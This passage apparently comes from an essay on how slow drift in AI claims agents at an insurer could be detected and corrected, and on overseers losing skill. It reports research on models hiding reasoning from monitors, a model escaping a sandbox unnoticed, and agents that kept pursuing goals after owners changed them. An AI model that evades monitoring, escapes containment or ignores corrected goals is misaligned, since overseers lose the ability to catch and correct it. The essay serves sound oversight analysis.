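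If the audit exposes the drift after seven months instead of 20, the insurer wrongly refuses about 4,400 fewer people and, at $3,000 a claim, pays out about $13 million more. The audit is a loss in the department's accounts because it adds three salaries and raises payouts. A manager with a cost target therefore has good reason to cut it, though a board that fears lawsuits may still want it.

### What an inspector can compare

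An inspector needs to compare the agents with something that has not drifted, such as a fixed set of past claims. The insurer could keep 400 valid claims from January and have the agents decide them again every few months. If the agents refused 8 of them at first and refuse 28 now, the agents have changed. If they still refuse 8 while the audit of current claims finds 28 in 400, the incoming claims have changed. An audit of current claims alone cannot separate these causes.

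Some drift comes from the notes and history that agents accumulate, so replaying the old files in a fresh session would miss it. The insurer would have to pass the files through the working agents, which might then recognize the test. The trading simulations also used a baseline, but only within single sessions.

An independent measure has the best record in a working system, since a count of chronic illnesses exposed the bias in the health-risk score. In the autopilot studies, pilots with a correct display caught a slow roll early. That fault is more like drift than the bias in the score is, but it was over within minutes.

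A trend display shows how far a figure has moved since the start, so staff don't have to remember the starting value. The phone-screen researchers recommended something similar but did not test it, and the run lengths of control charts are calculated. The insurer's dashboard already displays a trend, but it tracks closing times, which are the wrong figure to follow.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

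Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads these steps can detect both that an agent refused a claim and why. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in December 2026 that such monitoring is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI model reviews another's actions and reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated in May.

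凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

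AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

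Researchers at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they report that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

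The tests measured whether models could hide something on one task when told to. A drifting claims agent may have nothing to hide. It might write that the file has no receipt, that the policy requires proof of purchase, and that it will refuse the claim. That reasoning would be honest, so a monitor would pass it both before and after the agent drifted. The drift would be in how often the agent refuses such claims when it could have phoned the claimant first.

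A monitor could still use agents' reasoning to detect drift by counting how often particular details appear. An insurer could chart each month how often its agents cite missing paperwork or mention closing times. AISI's findings are a problem for this method too, because an upgrade to a model that writes less would lower the count even if refusals were rising. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring acknowledges that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

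| Method | Closest test | Did it involve slow drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Trading simulations that compared agents with an unpressured run | Yes, but within one session and with known answers |
| Independent measure | Health-risk audit; autopilot simulators | A lasting bias, not shown to grow; faults lasting minutes at most |
| Trend display | Calculated run lengths for control charts | By calculation only |
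| Reading the reasoning | AISI's omission and sandbox tests | No, single tasks under instruction |

None of these tests followed a working function while it drifted for months.

### Dating the start and settling the intention

Staff who accept that the refusal rate is too high still have to work out which past decisions to doubt. This is easy after a sudden failure, because a jump of 20 points would show in one day's claims as about 67 wrongful refusals on top of the usual seven.

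To date the drift, adjusters would have to decide old samples again. The monthly figure from 400 valid claims varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is as much as the drift adds in nearly three months. Adjusters therefore cannot date the start of the drift to within half a year from one month's sample. Quadrupling the sample halves the error, and pooling many months helps more, but both take adjusters away from current claims.

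In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It treats investigation after an incident as a separate part of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring during use, and warns that AI systems may become harder to investigate. Someone investigating drift has no incident to start from and depends on whatever records the insurer kept.

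It is also unclear what state the staff should restore, because January's agents already refused some valid claims, and some later changes, such as asking for more photographs, were sensible.

A written standard from before the drift would help correct it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. They recommended that safety cases name the events that should trigger a new assessment, explain how operating data will feed back into them, and state when they cease to hold. DeepMind had limited its case to immediate successors within four months but had not tied that limit to measurable criteria. They warned that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a mechanism for keeping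 it valid.

The insurer's version could define a valid claim as one that an adjuster with the policy and a telephone would pay. It could require a review whenever audits put wrongful refusals above 3 percent or the underlying model changed. Barrett and colleagues drew their advice from established practice in aviation, rail and nuclear energy, and did not test it on AI systems.

### Stopping the agents and reopening old files

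When the agents refuse 7 percent of valid claims, they still decide the other 93 percent correctly, so stopping them could do more harm than leaving them on. Without them, people would have to decide 12,000 claims a month, which would take 75 adjusters. Sending people only the claims the agents refuse would mean 2,700 files a month and 17 adjusters, assuming, as I do from here on, that the agents refuse every invalid claim. An insurer that kept only a few staff for complaints would have too few adjusters for either option.

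The insurer can redirect the agents instead, but editing their instructions may not be enough. In the trading simulations, some models kept pursuing the old goal after the owner changed it, and new agents tended to continue the drift they found in their predecessors' records. The four controls from the email experiment can block future actions that break a checkable rule but do not reopen past decisions.

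There is also some evidence from human organizations. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency infractions that received a congressional hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur. Even if the hearings caused the whole difference, more than four-fifths of the recurrences would remain. Some of the difference may instead come from how Congress chooses which infractions to examine.

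Undoing the effects takes the most work because staff do not know which refusals were wrong and have to reread all of them from the affected period. The table compares the sudden failure with the drift of 0.25 points a month, using the same volumes as before.

| | Sudden failure, repaired in 3 days | Drift, noticed after 7 months | Drift, noticed after 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals to reread | 420 | 16,000 | 49,000 |
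| Extra wrongful refusals among them | 200 | 600 | 5,000 |
| Extra wrongful refusals per 100 files | 48 | 4 | 10 |
| Work for one adjuster | 2.6 months | 100 months | 306 months |

The drift that staff notice after 20 months wrongly refuses 25 times as many people as the sudden failure, and finding those people takes more than 100 times as much work. Noticing the drift earlier greatly reduces the harm, but staff still find few wrongful refusals for the number of cases they review, because most refusals from the early months were correct. If staff have worked out that the drift is concentrated in claims with little documentation, they could save time by reviewing those first.

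Late payment with interest can make up for many wrongful refusals, though not for all of the harm in other functions. The manufacturer of the health-risk score could change what the software predicted, but patients it had ranked too low could not get back the nursing time they had missed.

### Overseers who change as well

Every step so far relies on adjusters who can still judge a claim without the agents. Barrett and colleagues describe how an organization can unintentionally lose this kind of expertise. A team first uses AI for low-risk work such as code review, unit tests and documentation. As the model does this work well, managers give it more autonomy and check it less, and it takes over tasks from senior engineers. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand the system well enough to recognize a fault.

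Drift can occur even with a fully aligned model, one whose goals match its developers', if oversight is inadequate. Barrett and colleagues call this pathway highly plausible without strong controls. They base that judgment on known patterns of organizational drift, not on observations at Google DeepMind.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* measured loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. It compared only procedures done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145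 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The 648 later procedures come to about 34 per doctor, so the fall means doctors had, on average, about two fewer patients with a finding over three months. Hardly any doctor could notice a change that small from experience alone.

The study was observational and compared procedures before and after, so a different mix of patients, a seasonal pattern or an existing trend could explain some of the fall. It also covered only one country and six months.

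A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
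|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after removal. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. The trial was limited because doctors estimated polyp sizes by eye, some of the inexperienced ones performed few procedures in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

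Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. The loss may therefore be temporary. At the insurer, an adjuster who audits claims while the agents handle the rest is like the Polish doctors, and one who takes over after the agents stop is like the Norwegian doctors. If the explanation holds, adjusters' skill would be weakest during the audits meant to reveal drift.

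The effect on the adjusters would probably be larger than either study found. The software only marked spots on the screen, so the doctors kept examining patients and making decisions, while the adjusters may decide almost nothing for two years. Neither study tested whether doctors would notice if the software got worse.

If overseers become less sensitive over time, the loss formula needs a threshold that rises. With N and r as before, θ as the threshold at the start and s as its monthly rise, staff notice after θ/(r − s) months, and the loss becomes:

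loss before notice = N × r × θ² / (2(r − s)²)

If refusals rise by 0.25 points a month and staff notice a rise of 5 points, they notice after 20 months, with a loss of 5,000 people. If their threshold also rises by 0.1 points a month, they notice after 33 months, and the loss grows to about 13,900. If the threshold rises as fast as the refusals, they never notice. A jump of 20 points would still be obvious on the first day. The rate of 0.1 points is invented, because the colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors did the task, not how well they monitored the software.

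A decline in human oversight can also affect the agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers often treat users' approvals as evidence of success. Tired overseers approve plans that read smoothly, so training on those approvals can produce agents whose plans are easy to skim. Such plans would make careful review less likely, without anyone intending it.

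Proposed defences include watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, having staff record their own decision before they see the agent's, and having them regularly do the work unaided. Another is to plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. An insurer could also use canaries to correct its audit. If adjusters catch only 60 percent of planted wrongful refusals, an audited rate of 3 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 5 percent.

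This position paper reports no tests of these defences. It warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work toward whatever the monitoring measures. Some evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

### Using the time that drift allows

Some slow problems have been corrected without a crisis. Anthropic made loss-making weeks rare at its office shop, but those losses were visible in the accounts from the start. The health-risk score is a closer parallel to an insurer's situation, because the harm fell on outsiders and did not show in the usual figures. The researchers and the manufacturer acted without a disaster forcing them to, although it is not clear that the bias had drifted.

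Because the drift is slow, managers also have time to test a repair, which staff did not have on the Wednesday after the format change. For two months, managers could send half of the thinly documented refusals to adjusters, leave the other half with the agents, and compare the results before changing the whole department. The Norwegian trial gives some hope that the adjusters' skill may come back once they do the work themselves.

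Correction depends on someone checking for drift, and claimants wait in the meantime. If refusals rise steadily and staff notice in the twentieth month, the people wrongly refused because of the drift will already have waited nearly seven months on average. If 17 extra adjusters then start reviewing the 49,000 old refusals, the last claimants will hear back a year and a half later.
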